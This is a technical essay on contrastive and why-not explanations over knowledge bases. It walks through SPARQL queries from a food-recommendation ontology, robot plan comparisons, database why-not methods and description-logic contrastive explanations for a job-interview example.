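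The query therefore never returns being out of season as a reason against a dish. In the released sample data, it is autumn and the rival dish is a strawberry tart, but strawberries are available in spring. An obvious answer would be that squash is in season and strawberries are not, but the axioms do not put Spring in the class Foil, because Spring has no relation to the system. The query can return only the user's strawberry allergy.

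The bottom-right cell looks like an oversight. If UserA is allergic to tuna and a diet forbids tuna, that counts in the diet's favour, yet the axioms put tuna in neither class. The absence of broccoli from the squash soup can't be a Fact either, because the axioms classify only characteristics that something has.

### The contrastive query, line by line

Here is the first half of the printed query with shorter names. The letters I and J in the comments mark where each half begins and don't refer to anything in the data.

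```
SELECT DISTINCT ?factType ?fact ?againstType ?against
WHERE {
  :WhyThisSoupOverThat :hasPrimaryParameter ?a .
  :WhyThisSoupOverThat :hasSecondaryParameter ?b .
  # I
  ?a :hasCharacteristic ?fact .
  ?fact a :Fact .
  ?fact a ?factType .
  ?factType rdfs:subClassOf+ :Characteristic .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?factType rdfs:subClassOf :Knowledge }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?s rdfs:subClassOf ?factType }
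  # J: the same six lines for ?b and ?against, with :Foil for :Fact
}
```

The first two patterns look up the soups, so `?a` is the squash soup and `?b` the broccoli soup. The next two find characteristics of the squash soup that belong to the class Fact, which leaves Autumn. The remaining four lines of that half find the kind of characteristic. The plus sign after `subClassOf` lets the engine climb any number of levels, the first filter removes the label Fact itself, and the last filter keeps only classes that have no subclasses. That is why the row contains SeasonCharacteristic without the broader SystemCharacteristic. The second half does the same for the broccoli soup and the class Foil. The result is:

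| factType | fact | againstType | against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonCharacteristic | Autumn | AllergicFoodCharacteristic | Broccoli |

The last filter works only because Padhiar and colleagues queried an exported file as plain data. In OWL, every class is a subclass of itself, so an engine that applied the full OWL rules while answering would find a subclass for every class, and the filter would remove every row. The published row suggests that the exported file left out such trivial statements.

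### Three meanings of "foil" in one query

The food ontology's documentation from Tetherless World uses "foil" in three of the senses described earlier, and each corresponds to a different part of the query:

| Meaning of "foil" | Pattern that finds it | In the soup case |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected alternative, as in Lipton | `?b` | BroccoliCheddarSoup |
| Facts that would have led to the alternative | `?b :hasCharacteristic ?x . ?x a :Fact` | Cheddar, if the user likes cheddar |
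| Reasons against the alternative | `?b :hasCharacteristic ?x . ?x a :Foil` | Broccoli |

The middle pattern misses the best candidate in the data, that UserA likes the broccoli soup. The class Fact contains only characteristics of a dish, and the soup is not a characteristic of itself. The user's liking for a whole dish therefore never appears in an answer, although their liking for one of its ingredients can.

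The printed query uses only the first and third meanings. It collects points for the squash soup and points against the broccoli soup. It leaves out points against the squash soup and points for the broccoli soup, so it would return the same row even if UserA disliked squash.

Chari and colleagues redid the food case in the Explanation Ontology to explain the choice of creamed broccoli soup over tomato soup, and described the foils as facts "not in support of" the tomato soup. This wording is looser than the axiom because it might cover a neutral property as well as a reason against the soup, such as tomatoes being out of season.

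### When both soups are in season

Padhiar and colleagues say that they want facts that support only the first dish and foils that oppose only the second. The printed query has no line that enforces "only". To see the effect, we can add one triple:

| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Broccoli | isAvailableIn | Autumn |

Both soups now have Autumn as a characteristic, but the query still returns Autumn and Broccoli. UserA would read that the squash soup is better because it is in season, although the broccoli soup is in season too. Under Lipton's difference condition, this does not explain the choice. The fault could not appear with the released sample data, because strawberries are not available in autumn there.

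Two filters supply the missing check:

```
FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?b :hasCharacteristic ?fact }
FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?a :hasCharacteristic ?against }
```

With these added, the query correctly rejects Autumn but returns nothing. Each row needs both a fact and a reason against, so losing the only fact also removes the broccoli allergy, even though the allergy is a real difference between the soups.

The same design causes trouble when there are many reasons, because the query pairs every fact with every reason against. Three facts and four reasons against produce twelve rows. A program that wrote one sentence per row would repeat each fact four times and imply connections between unrelated reasons.

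The solution is to search for the two kinds of reason separately and put the results in one list:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?role ?reason
WHERE {
  { :WhyThisSoupOverThat :hasPrimaryParameter ?a ;
                         :hasSecondaryParameter ?b .
    ?a :hasCharacteristic ?reason .
    ?reason a :Fact .
    FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?b :hasCharacteristic ?reason }
    BIND ("for the first dish" AS ?role) }
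  UNION
  { :WhyThisSoupOverThat :hasPrimaryParameter ?a ;
                         :hasSecondaryParameter ?b .
    ?b :hasCharacteristic ?reason .
    ?reason a :Foil .
    FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?a :hasCharacteristic ?reason }
    BIND ("against the second dish" AS ?role) } }
```

`UNION` collects the rows from both blocks, and `BIND` labels each row. The lines that look up the dishes have to appear in both blocks because a filter can use only the variables in its own block. Without those lines, the first filter would match any dish and would remove Autumn because the squash soup has it.

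Here is how the three versions behave in three situations:

| Situation | Printed query | Printed query with filters | Corrected query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph gives no season for broccoli | Autumn with Broccoli | Autumn with Broccoli | For: Autumn. Against: Broccoli |
| Broccoli is available in autumn | Autumn with Broccoli | Nothing | Against: Broccoli |
| No season for broccoli; UserA is allergic to milk instead, and both soups contain it | Autumn with Milk | Nothing | For: Autumn |

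The third situation is the most worrying. The printed query supports the squash soup by citing milk, an allergen the soup also contains. The corrected query omits milk because both dishes contain it, but its answer is still dangerous because it recommends the soup without a warning. A recommender for people with allergies would need another block that lists every reason against the first dish, including those that also apply to the second.

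The corrected query also has a weakness in the first situation, where it counts Autumn as a difference because no triple connects broccoli to autumn. Under the open-world assumption, broccoli may well be in season even though that triple is missing.

### Whose allergy is it?

The axioms cause another fault. A food belongs to AllergicFoodCharacteristic if it is an allergen for at least one user, and neither the query nor the question individual identifies the person asking. Suppose UserA and UserB are in the same graph, and only UserB is allergic to broccoli. When UserA asks about the soups, the query still returns Broccoli, and the resulting sentence describes an allergy UserA doesn't have.

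The Explanation Ontology already has a relation, `asks`, between a person and their question. If the graph contains the triple "UserA asks WhyThisSoupOverThat", two more patterns in the second block of the corrected query solve the problem:

```
?u :asks :WhyThisSoupOverThat .
?u :isOpposedBy ?reason .
```

A check on `isOpposedBy` covers its sub-properties `isAllergicTo`, `dislikes` and `forbids`. Liked foods need a similar check, and so do seasons if the graph also describes a system in the southern hemisphere, where it is spring. Without these checks, each user needs a separate graph.

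The usual way of testing an ontology would not catch these faults. Padhiar and colleagues ran three tests, each consisting of one competency question, one query and the expected result. *Ontology for Personalized Recipe Recommendations Supporting Sustainability, Personal Preferences, and Health Restrictions* (2025), which covers nutrients, environmental scores and explainable recommendations, still uses this method and checks its competency questions with SPARQL. Such a test shows that the query can return the right answer, but finding out whether it also returns wrong ones requires cases in which the usual answer would be a mistake.

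### The recommender plays no part

The graph contains the triple "SystemA proposes ButternutSquashSoup", but no pattern in the contextual or the contrastive query matches it, so deleting it would not change the answers.

We could also turn the question round. Suppose that broccoli is in season, that UserA is allergic to it, and that UserA dislikes squash. The printed query gives these results:

| Question | Row | Resulting answer |
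|---|---|---|
| Why squash soup over broccoli soup? | Autumn with Broccoli | It is in season, and you are allergic to broccoli |
| Why broccoli soup over squash soup? | Autumn with Squash | It is in season, and you dislike squash |

The same knowledge base argues for both soups, depending on which one the question puts first. Health Coach proposed only one of them.

On van Fraassen's account, the second question should not get an answer at all, because it rests on a mistake about what happened. Two lines would enforce this:

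```
:SystemA :proposes ?a .
FILTER NOT EXISTS { :SystemA :proposes ?b }
```

Even then, the query would confirm only that Health Coach proposed the soup. The reasons would still come from the ontology, and they support the recommendation but don't show what caused it.

This limitation is more serious in Padhiar and colleagues' third query, which is for counterfactual explanations. A user whom Health Coach has advised to eat sushi asks, "What if I was pregnant?" The query finds that pregnancy forbids sushi and recommends spinach, an ingredient of spinach frittata. According to the written answer, the user would get a suggestion to eat the frittata. But the query finds only what the dietary rules in the ontology imply. Nobody ran Health Coach again with a pregnant user, and it might have suggested something else, or even sushi again.

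### Comparing like with like in robot plans

The contrastive query compares a season with an allergen, but Lipton's condition requires corresponding events, and Miller's contrastive causes are two values of the same variable, such as four wings and two wings. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing two options property by property.

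In their example, someone asks a robot to bring a drink without saying which one. The robot makes two plans, to fetch tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge, and adds their properties to its knowledge base:

| Plan | Number of tasks | Cost | Expected duration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing tea | 6 | 27 | 27 |
| Bringing cola | 8 | 59 | 59 |

Rules then compare the plans:

1. For each property, the rules compare the two values. Lower is better, so the cost of the tea plan "has better quality value than" the cost of the cola plan.
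2. From this result, the rules add a relation between the plans themselves, such as "is cheaper plan than".
3. If every property of one plan is better, the rules add that it "is better plan than" the other.

When the properties favour different options, the rules add no verdict. Lipton left open how to handle a mixture of reasons, and this is a cautious way to do so. For the soups, there would be no verdict whenever the season favoured one and the user's taste the other. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues present the rule as an example, and suggest that other designers could weight the properties differently.

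A separate algorithm turns the comparison into text. It retrieves triples about both plans at one of three levels of detail, from the direct relations between the plans down to the values of their properties. Then it removes the triples the plans share. Two triples count as shared if they have the same relation, object and time interval but different subjects, and are both positive or both negative. This step makes up for the missing filters and works for any relation. Finally, the algorithm groups the remaining triples into sentences, with "while" between contrasting facts. The first sentence for the drinks is "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'".

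The reasons are more closely tied to the decision than in the food ontology. If the robot follows its own verdict, the cost in the text is one of the properties that determined its choice. But the text also describes the order of the tasks, which the rules do not use, and does not distinguish it from the cost.

The pruning step depends on names, so it keeps some false differences. In the published example, the text lists "T5-give object" for the tea plan and "T7-give object" for the cola plan, although both plans end by handing over the drink and only the step number differs. Costs have a similar problem, because the ontology represents each plan's cost as a separate individual. If both plans cost 27, the algorithm would still keep the statements that one has "tea cost" and the other "cola cost".

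Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared the algorithm with an earlier one that described each plan separately, using 30 pairs of plans from planning competitions. They estimated listening times from word counts and a standard speaking rate. At the highest level of detail, the average number of triples fell from about 306 to 91, and the listening time fell from 13 minutes to just over four. At the lowest level, the listening time rose from 5.3 seconds to 8.7, because only the new text says how the plans compare. They had not yet asked users whether the texts helped them, but they planned a user study.

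Even four minutes is too long for a conversation with a robot, so they also propose comparing only one kind of information, such as the plans' measured properties. In the drinks example, this reduces 15 triples to seven and removes the list of tasks, including the false difference about handing over the drink.

The algorithm can store explicit negative statements, such as that a plan does not include a certain task, but it doesn't need one to report a difference. If a property appears for only one plan, the algorithm has nothing to match it with, so it keeps the property when pruning. In a comparison of the soups, it would keep the squash soup's link to autumn as long as the graph gave no season for broccoli.

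## What a knowledge base can say about what is absent

A property that favours the fact explains a contrast only if the foil lacks it, so a contrastive answer needs some claim about absence. But a knowledge base mostly stores what is true, and a missing triple can mean either that something is false or that nobody entered it. For example, if nobody has recorded a season for broccoli, both the robot algorithm and the corrected soup query treat the gap as a difference between the dishes.

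### A difference that comes from missing data

Suppose broccoli is in season in UserA's region this autumn, but no triple records it. The `FILTER NOT EXISTS` check in the corrected query keeps Autumn as a reason for the squash soup. UserA reads that the squash soup is in season and the other soup isn't, which is false. Adding the missing triple would remove this reason.

A query without negation cannot go wrong in this way. New triples can only add rows to its result, so if all the triples are true, every row stays correct. *Completeness and Soundness Guarantees for Conjunctive SPARQL Queries over RDF Data Sources*, by Darari, Nutt and colleagues, gives an example with negation, a query to Wikidata, a large collaborative knowledge base, for countries that are not founders of the European Union. The query correctly returns Spain, but it would also have returned Spain if Spain had been a founder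 and nobody had recorded it. `MINUS`, which removes the rows that match a second pattern, has the same weakness.

Under the open-world assumption, a reasoner leaves a fact undecided if the knowledge base neither implies it nor rules it out. The food ontology's method runs the Pellet reasoner and then queries the same data. If the query negates such a fact, it treats the fact as false, even though Pellet left it undecided.

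A reasoner cannot infer that something is absent merely because a triple is missing, which may be why the released food ontology differs from its written definition of a foil. Padhiar and colleagues count something as a foil if it supports a dish but is absent from the user's situation, as when apples are available in autumn but it is spring. The released axioms rely on allergies, dislikes and prohibitions, which are positive links that a reasoner can find.

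### Recording what is not so

OWL lets people state a negative outright, for example that the broccoli soup does not have Autumn as a characteristic. Four triple patterns can then replace the first filter in the corrected query:

```
?n a owl:NegativePropertyAssertion ;
   owl:sourceIndividual ?b ;
   owl:assertionProperty :hasCharacteristic ;
   owl:targetIndividual ?reason .
```

The query now returns Autumn only if someone has recorded that the other soup lacks it. This requires many statements, because most dishes lack most properties. The statements also have to be about the dish itself. Recording that broccoli is unavailable in autumn does not establish that the soup lacks Autumn, because the soup may have other ingredients that are available then.

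Declaring two classes disjoint lets a reasoner infer a negative fact about every member of each. Suppose an ontology makes the class of broccoli-free dishes disjoint from the class of dishes with broccoli as an ingredient. If someone puts the squash soup in the first class, the reasoner can conclude that it contains no broccoli. UserA needs this reason most, and an ingredient list that omits broccoli does not establish it, since the list may be incomplete. If someone later lists broccoli as an ingredient of the soup, the reasoner will report a contradiction.

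### Declaring a topic complete

Darari and colleagues use completeness statements to declare that a data source contains every fact on some topic. They define these statements by comparing the available graph with an ideal graph that also contains every true triple the source is missing. A statement has a pattern, such as "the EU has founder ?f", and holds if every match for the pattern in the ideal graph is also in the available one. Once Wikidata has such a statement for EU founders, Spain's absence from the list shows that Spain is not a founder.

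A statement that a graph is complete can also cover a topic with no entries. In one example, a graph is declared complete for the official languages of the United States and lists none, which amounts to recording that there are none. This was correct when the example was written, but a presidential order made English the official language in 2025, so the statement is now false for any graph that nobody has updated. Statements about seasonal food would need even more frequent checks.

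They also show why the check should look at the data. Suppose we have statements that Wikidata is complete for the EU's founders, and for the official languages of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. These statements alone do not establish that Wikidata can completely answer "Who are the founders, and what are their languages?", because they do not identify the founders. A program that first looks up the founders finds exactly those six countries, and can then confirm that the answer is complete.

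The soups need the same kind of check. To establish that no ingredient of the broccoli soup is available in autumn, a graph needs three completeness statements:

| Topic that must be complete | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The ingredients of the broccoli soup | An unlisted ingredient is in season |
| The seasons of broccoli | Broccoli is in season, but nobody recorded it |
| The seasons of cheddar | Cheddar is available in autumn, but nobody recorded it |

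The running example leaves out the cheddar, so the first statement would be false until someone adds it. Cheddar is available all year, so once the graph contains this, the broccoli soup also has Autumn as a characteristic, and the season no longer separates the dishes. To compare the main vegetables, the query would have to select them specifically.

The method cannot verify completeness statements, and it assumes that the data contain gaps but no errors. However, Darari and colleagues count about 52,000 editor-verified statements on the film site IMDb that a cast or crew list is complete.

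### Closing some relations and leaving others open

A developer can also declare a whole class or relation closed, so that whatever is missing from it is false, and leave the rest open. In OWL, one way is to define a class by listing its members, for example autumn foods as squash, apples and pumpkins. Because OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing, a reasoner can conclude that broccoli is not an autumn food only if the ontology also states that broccoli is different from each item on the list.

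Which properties to close depends on how people collect the data. Recipes usually list all their ingredients, so closing `hasIngredient` is fairly safe for a curated recipe collection. Closing `likes` would treat every food the user has never mentioned as one they don't like. Closing `isAllergicTo` could be dangerous, because a user who skipped the question would appear to have no allergies.

An alternative is to keep "unknown" as a possible result and ask the user. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for police agencies that need to know whether they may share data. Its SPARQL rules can classify an action as obligatory, prohibited, permitted or optional. If no rule applies, the result is "indecisive", and the system uses decision trees to choose which missing information to request. A food recommender could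 ask UserA to check whether the local shop has fresh broccoli. The system also stores each request in a separate graph, which in a food recommender would keep another user's allergy out of UserA's answer.

### Asking why an item is missing

Database researchers approach absence from the other direction. Someone runs a query, does not find an item they expected, and asks why not. This requires a query that made the selection, and Health Coach uses a learned model instead. So suppose a simpler recommender chooses dishes for UserA like this:

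```
SELECT DISTINCT ?dish
WHERE {
  ?dish a :Food .                     # 1
  ?dish :hasIngredient ?i .           # 2
  ?i :isAvailableIn :Autumn .         # 3
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {                 # 4
    ?dish :hasIngredient ?x .
    :UserA :isAllergicTo ?x } }
```

With the ten original triples, the query returns only the squash soup. UserA asks why the broccoli soup is missing. There are three kinds of answer:

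| What the answer is about | Answer for the broccoli soup |
|---|---|
| The query | The season condition or the allergy filter removed it |
| The data | It would pass the season condition if broccoli were available in autumn |
| Classes in an ontology | No dish with broccoli is in the results |

### Answers that blame the query

*Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) is the usual reference for the first kind. Methods of this kind find the data that could have produced the missing item, follow them through the steps of the query, and report the step that removed them. Lines 1 and 2 keep the broccoli soup, and line 3 removes it because no triple gives broccoli a season.

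But line 4 would have removed the soup as well. If the method applied the allergy filter first, it would give the allergy as the reason instead. *Efficiently and Effectively Answering Why-Not Questions based on Provenance Polynomials* identifies this problem in existing methods, which give different explanations for the same query because each traces the data through one particular arrangement of the query's operations. For UserA, the arrangement would determine whether the answer mentions the allergy.

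*SPARTA* (2026) uses the technique to repair queries written by a language model. When a query returns nothing, the program removes conditions until it gets a result, picks a row, and finds the condition that excludes that row. The model then rewrites only that condition, for example by lowering a salary threshold from 800,000 to 600,000. This suits someone who wants any result, but UserA is asking about a particular soup.

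ANNA, short for "Answering Why-Not Questions on SPARQL", applies the idea to graphs. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Answering why-not questions on SPARQL queries*, a user looks for films that Tim Burton has directed since 1990, and wonders why two of them are missing. ANNA works as follows:

1. It puts the missing film into the query in place of the variable, and checks whether the triple patterns still match the graph.
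2. If they match, a later operation must have removed the film. ANNA follows the film through those operations and returns the one that dropped it. *Batman* came out in 1989, so the date filter removed it.
3. If they don't match, ANNA adds the triple patterns one at a time and modifies any that make the match fail. *The Nightmare Before Christmas* fails because Burton produced it but Henry Selick directed it. The answer is a modified query, for instance one with a different relation in place of "director".

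Step 3 is the main advance over methods for ordinary databases. Those methods match triple patterns through a series of joins, so they could show the user only that a join had failed, not which pattern caused the failure.

In *ANNA*, Yao, Liu and colleagues tested an early version of their system on DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, with 61 why-not questions about 42 queries. Of the explanations, 76.5% received the rating "strongly agree", the top of a five-point scale. Generating an explanation took about 5 seconds when the triple patterns were at fault and about 1.8 seconds when a later operation was. The ratings measure satisfaction, not whether people went on to write better queries.

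Wang and colleagues look for faults only in the query, on the strong assumption that the data are clean. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that, in a small hand-checked sample of failed queries, half the verified errors with empty results came from gaps in Wikidata. One query for the publisher of the novel *Writers & Lovers* identified the right book, but Wikidata had no publisher for it. In a case from *GraphRAGProv* (2026), a person's father and date of birth were both in the graph, but under two identifiers for the same person. The researchers themselves had to inspect the graph and query, because an empty result has no derivation to trace.

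For the broccoli soup, ANNA would find that line 3 doesn't match and modify it without reaching the allergy filter. If the graph recorded broccoli as an autumn vegetable, ANNA would correctly report that the allergy filter had removed the soup.

### Answers that blame the data

The second kind of answer keeps the query unchanged and identifies what the data would need to contain. *Reasoning about Explanations for Negative Query Answers in DL-Lite* (Calvanese, Ortiz and colleagues, 2013) develops this for DL-Lite, a family of description logics designed for large amounts of data. The method looks for statements about individuals that, when added to the ABox, make the item an answer without causing a contradiction. A smallest set of such statements is an abductive hypothesis.

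In their example, a university looks for everyone who teaches a course with a doctoral student in it. Carlo teaches a database course but is not in the results because his only student, Luca, is not known to be a doctoral student. One hypothesis is that Luca is a doctoral student. If the university's list of doctoral students is complete, the missing information must concern teaching or enrolment. Beppe, who is on the list, may take Carlo's course, or Carlo may teach another course that is missing from the data.

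This shows how closing part of the data improves the answers. Without the allergy filter, two single statements would each get the broccoli soup into the results:

- Broccoli is available in autumn.
- The broccoli soup contains butternut squash.

The second is valid but silly. If the developer treats the ingredient lists as complete, only the first remains. *Explanations for Negative Query Answers under Existential Rules* (Ceylan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2022) studies a related way to summarise many hypotheses, by finding the statements that appear in every one of them. Until the developer treats the ingredient lists as complete, no statement about the soup appears in every hypothesis.

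The allergy filter complicates this, because adding statements cannot make UserA less allergic. *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* points out that when a query uses negation, the smallest change to the data may have to include deletions. For the full query, one such change adds an autumn season for broccoli and deletes UserA's allergy. This identifies both obstacles, whereas methods that blame a single condition may miss one. But a program must not present the change as a suggestion. Finding the smallest change can also take a lot of computation in general. Comer and Tannen give an efficient method for a fixed query that negates only single statements, but line 4 negates a combination of two.

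### When the data contradict each other

Suppose a recipe site lists broccoli in the soup, while a shop labels the same soup broccoli-free. Together with the disjointness axiom from earlier, these two claims make the knowledge base inconsistent. It has no models, so by the usual definition of entailment every statement follows from it.

Researchers handle inconsistent data with repairs. A repair is a maximal consistent subset of the data, and under a common cautious approach an answer counts only if it follows from every repair. In *Explanations for Negative Query Answers under Inconsistency-Tolerant Semantics*, Lukasiewicz, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) explain a missing answer by the statements that a repair deletes. In their example, a database lists the same person as professor, reader, department chair, dean and pro vice-chancellor, although some of these roles exclude each other. Professors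 who are chairs can be elected for three years, and so can readers who are pro vice-chancellors. One repair deletes "reader" and "chair", which removes both routes to a three-year term and so explains why the system does not conclude that the person can be elected for three years. In earlier work, Bienvenu and others instead cite the remaining statements that conflict with each route.

In the soup case, one repair keeps the ingredient and the other keeps the label. Cautious inference accepts only answers that hold in every repair, so it does not return "The soup contains something UserA is allergic to". The explanation for the missing answer is that the second repair deletes the ingredient. Leaving this answer out could endanger UserA, so a recommender should warn them if any repair contains the allergen.

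### Answers in the terms of an ontology

ten Cate, Civili and colleagues (2015), in *High-Level Why-Not Explanations Using Ontologies*, look for a general description of what is missing, with no change to the query or data. Suppose a retailer's query lists which products each store has in stock, and someone asks why a particular headset is not listed for a particular store in San Francisco. The answer might be that no store in San Francisco has any bluetooth headsets.

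The explanation gives a class for each part of the missing item. Together, the classes must include the item and exclude everything in the results. ten Cate and colleagues look for the most general classes that do this, so if no store in California has the headsets, the explanation refers to California. Deciding whether any explanation exists is computationally hard in general, but manageable when the results have a small, fixed number of columns and the ontology uses a suitable language.

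For the soup, "dishes with broccoli" is such a class, and the answer is easy to read. But the definition only requires a pattern in the results, which need not be the reason for them. UserA likes the broccoli soup and has not said they like the only dish in the results. "No dish that you are known to like is in the results" therefore also meets the definition, although the query did not use UserA's likes.

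### From "why not Q?" to "why P rather than Q?"

When every dish has to meet the same conditions, a why-not answer can come close to a contrastive one. The squash soup met the condition that ruled out the broccoli soup, so that condition distinguishes the two.

This breaks down when there is more than one way to qualify. Suppose the recommender proposes any dish that is in season or that a dietitian has approved. The squash soup qualifies because it is in season, and no dietitian has approved either soup. If the graph is complete on both subjects, two accurate answers to "why not the broccoli soup?" are available:

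- Broccoli is not in season.
- No dietitian has approved the broccoli soup.

Each corresponds to one missing statement, so a method that looks for the smallest addition ranks them equally. But the second does not explain why the recommender proposed the squash soup rather than the broccoli soup, because the squash soup lacks approval too. The missing approval fails Lipton's difference condition, as does the syphilis that Smith and Jones share.

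Answering "why P?" and "why not Q?" separately does not guarantee a contrast. The answers could be "The squash soup is in season" and "No dietitian has approved the broccoli soup", which are both true but don't describe a difference between the soups. *WHY SO? or WHY NO?*, by Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, uses a single definition of cause, based on Halpern and Pearl's, for both answers and missing answers. The two explanations are then of the same kind, but the cause of one item's presence may still not correspond to the cause of the other's absence. To get a contrast, a program has to choose the squash soup's reason and the broccoli soup's missing statement together, so that both concern the season.

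## Computing the contrast by logical reasoning

Two overlapping groups of researchers have worked out how a program reasoning over a description logic knowledge base can choose the two halves of a contrast together. Both groups build on the older ideas of justifications, which explain why a statement follows from a knowledge base, and abductive hypotheses, which explain why a statement does not follow.

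### Two correct answers that do not match

Koopmann and colleagues use a small knowledge base about job interviews. Its TBox has three axioms:

- (a) Qualified ⊓ ∃publishedAt.Journal ⊑ Interviewed. Anyone who is qualified and has published at some journal gets an interview.
- (b) ∃leads.Group ⊔ ∃hasFunding.⊤ ⊑ Qualified. Anyone who leads a group or has some funding is qualified.
- (c) PostDoc ⊓ ∃leads.Group ⊑ ⊥. No postdoc leads a group.

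The symbols ⊓ and ⊔ mean "and" and "or", ∃ means "some", ⊤ stands for anything at all and ⊥ for a contradiction. The ABox has seven statements:

| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | publishedAt | AIJ |
| 2 | Bob | publishedAt | AAAI |
| 3 | AIJ | type | Journal |
| 4 | Alice | leads | KR |
| 5 | KR | type | Group |
| 6 | Alice | hasFunding | NSF |
| 7 | Bob | type | PostDoc |

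The knowledge base entails that Alice gets an interview but does not entail that Bob does. One justification for Alice's interview is that she published in a journal and leads a group. It consists of statements 1, 3, 4 and 5 with axioms (a) and (b), and it is minimal because the conclusion no longer follows if any member is removed. Statements 1, 3 and 6 give another justification, which relies on her funding instead.

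To explain why Bob did not get an interview, one abductive hypothesis adds two statements, that AAAI is a journal and that Bob has funding from *e*, a new individual standing for some unnamed funder. With these, Bob would get an interview too.

The two answers are that Alice leads a group and that Bob lacks funding. Both are correct, but they involve different ways of being qualified. Bob cannot tell from them whether Alice has funding or whether he would have to lead a group.

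### One pattern, filled in twice

Koopmann and colleagues solve this by building both halves from the same pattern. Their question, "Why is *a* an instance of C, and *b* not?", involves a knowledge base K, a class C, an individual *a* that K places in C, and an individual *b* that K does not place in C. This is the object contrast in van Bouwel and Weber's list.

A pattern is a set of statements with variables in place of individuals. An explanation has five components:

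- a common pattern, Com, which holds for both individuals;
- a difference pattern, Diff, which is meant to hold only for the fact;
- the fact evidence **c**, the individuals that replace the variables on Alice's side;
- the foil evidence **d**, the individuals that replace them on Bob's side;
- a conflict set Z, the existing statements that would have to go if the foil were true.

Let T be the TBox, A the ABox, and q the two patterns together. An explanation must meet five conditions:

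| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | T, q(**c**) ⊨ C(*a*) and T, q(**d**) ⊨ C(*b*) | The pattern is enough to put Alice in the class, and would be enough for Bob |
| C2 | K ⊨ q(**c**) | Alice's version of the pattern is true |
| C3 | K ⊨ Com(**d**) | The common part is true for Bob as well |
| C4 | q(**c**) is a smallest set that meets C1 and C2 | Alice's version contains nothing superfluous |
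| C5 | Z ⊆ A is a smallest set with T, (A \ Z) ∪ q(**d**) ⊭ ⊥ | Without Z, Bob's version contradicts nothing |

For the interviews, one explanation looks like this:

| | Alice's side | Bob's side |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements for x, y, z | Alice, AIJ, NSF | Bob, AAAI, *e* |
| Com: x publishedAt y | True | True |
| Diff: y type Journal | True | Missing |
| Diff: x hasFunding z | True | Missing |
| Conflict set | | Empty |

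By axioms (a) and (b), either column implies an interview, which gives C1. Statements 1, 3 and 6 give C2, and statement 2 gives C3. If any of the three lines were dropped, the conclusion for Alice would no longer follow, so C4 holds. A postdoc can have funding, so the conflict set can be empty.

In English, the answer is that both have published, but only Alice has a journal publication and funding on record. The qualifier "on record" is needed because a question of this kind requires only that K does not entail C(*b*), and under the open-world assumption Bob may have funding that nobody entered. Koopmann and colleagues word the answer as if Bob had no funding.

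The conditions also accept less useful answers. Com could be empty and Diff could contain all three lines, because no condition requires the difference to be missing for the foil. Only a further preference for small differences rules this out. Another choice is to use AIJ instead of AAAI on Bob's side. Then "AIJ is a journal" becomes common, and the difference is that Bob has not published at AIJ. Bob can act on that, whereas AAAI is a conference and is unlikely to become a journal. Both versions have two statements in the difference and one in common, so counting statements does not distinguish them.

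The conditions even allow the explanation that Alice is in the class Interviewed and Bob is not. To exclude it, Koopmann and colleagues define syntactic explanations, which may cite only statements in the ABox. Semantic explanations may also cite what the reasoner infers. The syntactic restriction can force an explanation to include an unnecessary difference, as they show with a different knowledge base in which professors are qualified and qualified nominees get a job offer. Alice is a professor and a nominee, while Bob is recorded only as qualified. A syntactic explanation has to say that Alice is a professor and a nominee and Bob is neither. A semantic one can put "qualified" in the common part and leave the nomination as the only difference, so Bob learns that he did not need to be a professor.

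### When the foil contradicts what is known

Suppose axiom (b) is changed so that funding no longer counts and only group leaders are qualified. Bob would then have to lead a group to be qualified, but he is a postdoc, and axiom (c) forbids postdocs from leading groups. Most accounts of abduction require a hypothesis to be consistent with the knowledge base, so they would yield no informative answer for Bob.

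The conflict set allows one:

| | Alice's side | Bob's side |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements for x, y, z | Alice, AIJ, KR | Bob, AAAI, KR |
| Com: x publishedAt y | True | True |
| Com: z type Group | True | True |
| Diff: y type Journal | True | Missing |
| Diff: x leads z | True | Missing |
| Conflict set | | Bob type PostDoc |

Bob would have had an interview if AAAI were a journal and he led the KR group, but he cannot lead a group because he is a postdoc. Removing the statement that KR is a group would not resolve this contradiction, because Bob's side of the pattern adds it again. The contradiction can be resolved only by removing the statement that Bob is a postdoc.

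### Which explanation to prefer

Koopmann and colleagues consider three ways to choose among several explanations: by the smallest difference, the smallest conflict set, or the largest common part. An explanation's difference can count as smallest if no other explanation's difference is a proper subset of it, or if none has fewer statements. With the original axioms, the explanations through funding and through group leadership both have a smallest difference. The funding explanation causes no conflicts, while the group leadership explanation has a larger common part.

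The computational complexity depends on the logic. EL builds classes only from "and" and "some", and cannot express a contradiction. EL⊥ adds ⊥, which lets it state that classes are disjoint. ALC adds "not", which also lets it express "or" and "only". The table gives the complexity of checking that a given syntactic explanation is the preferred one.

| Preference | EL⊥ | ALC |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference, by inclusion | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
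| Smallest difference, by number | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Smallest conflict set, new individuals allowed | EXPTIME-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| Smallest conflict set, no new individuals | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Largest common part, by number | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Polynomial-time problems stay manageable as the knowledge base grows. No known method solves coNP-complete problems without taking exponential time in the worst case, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably require it. Problems complete for coNEXPTIME are thought to be harder still. In ALC, entailment alone is already EXPTIME-complete, so most of the second column reflects how hard the reasoning itself is.

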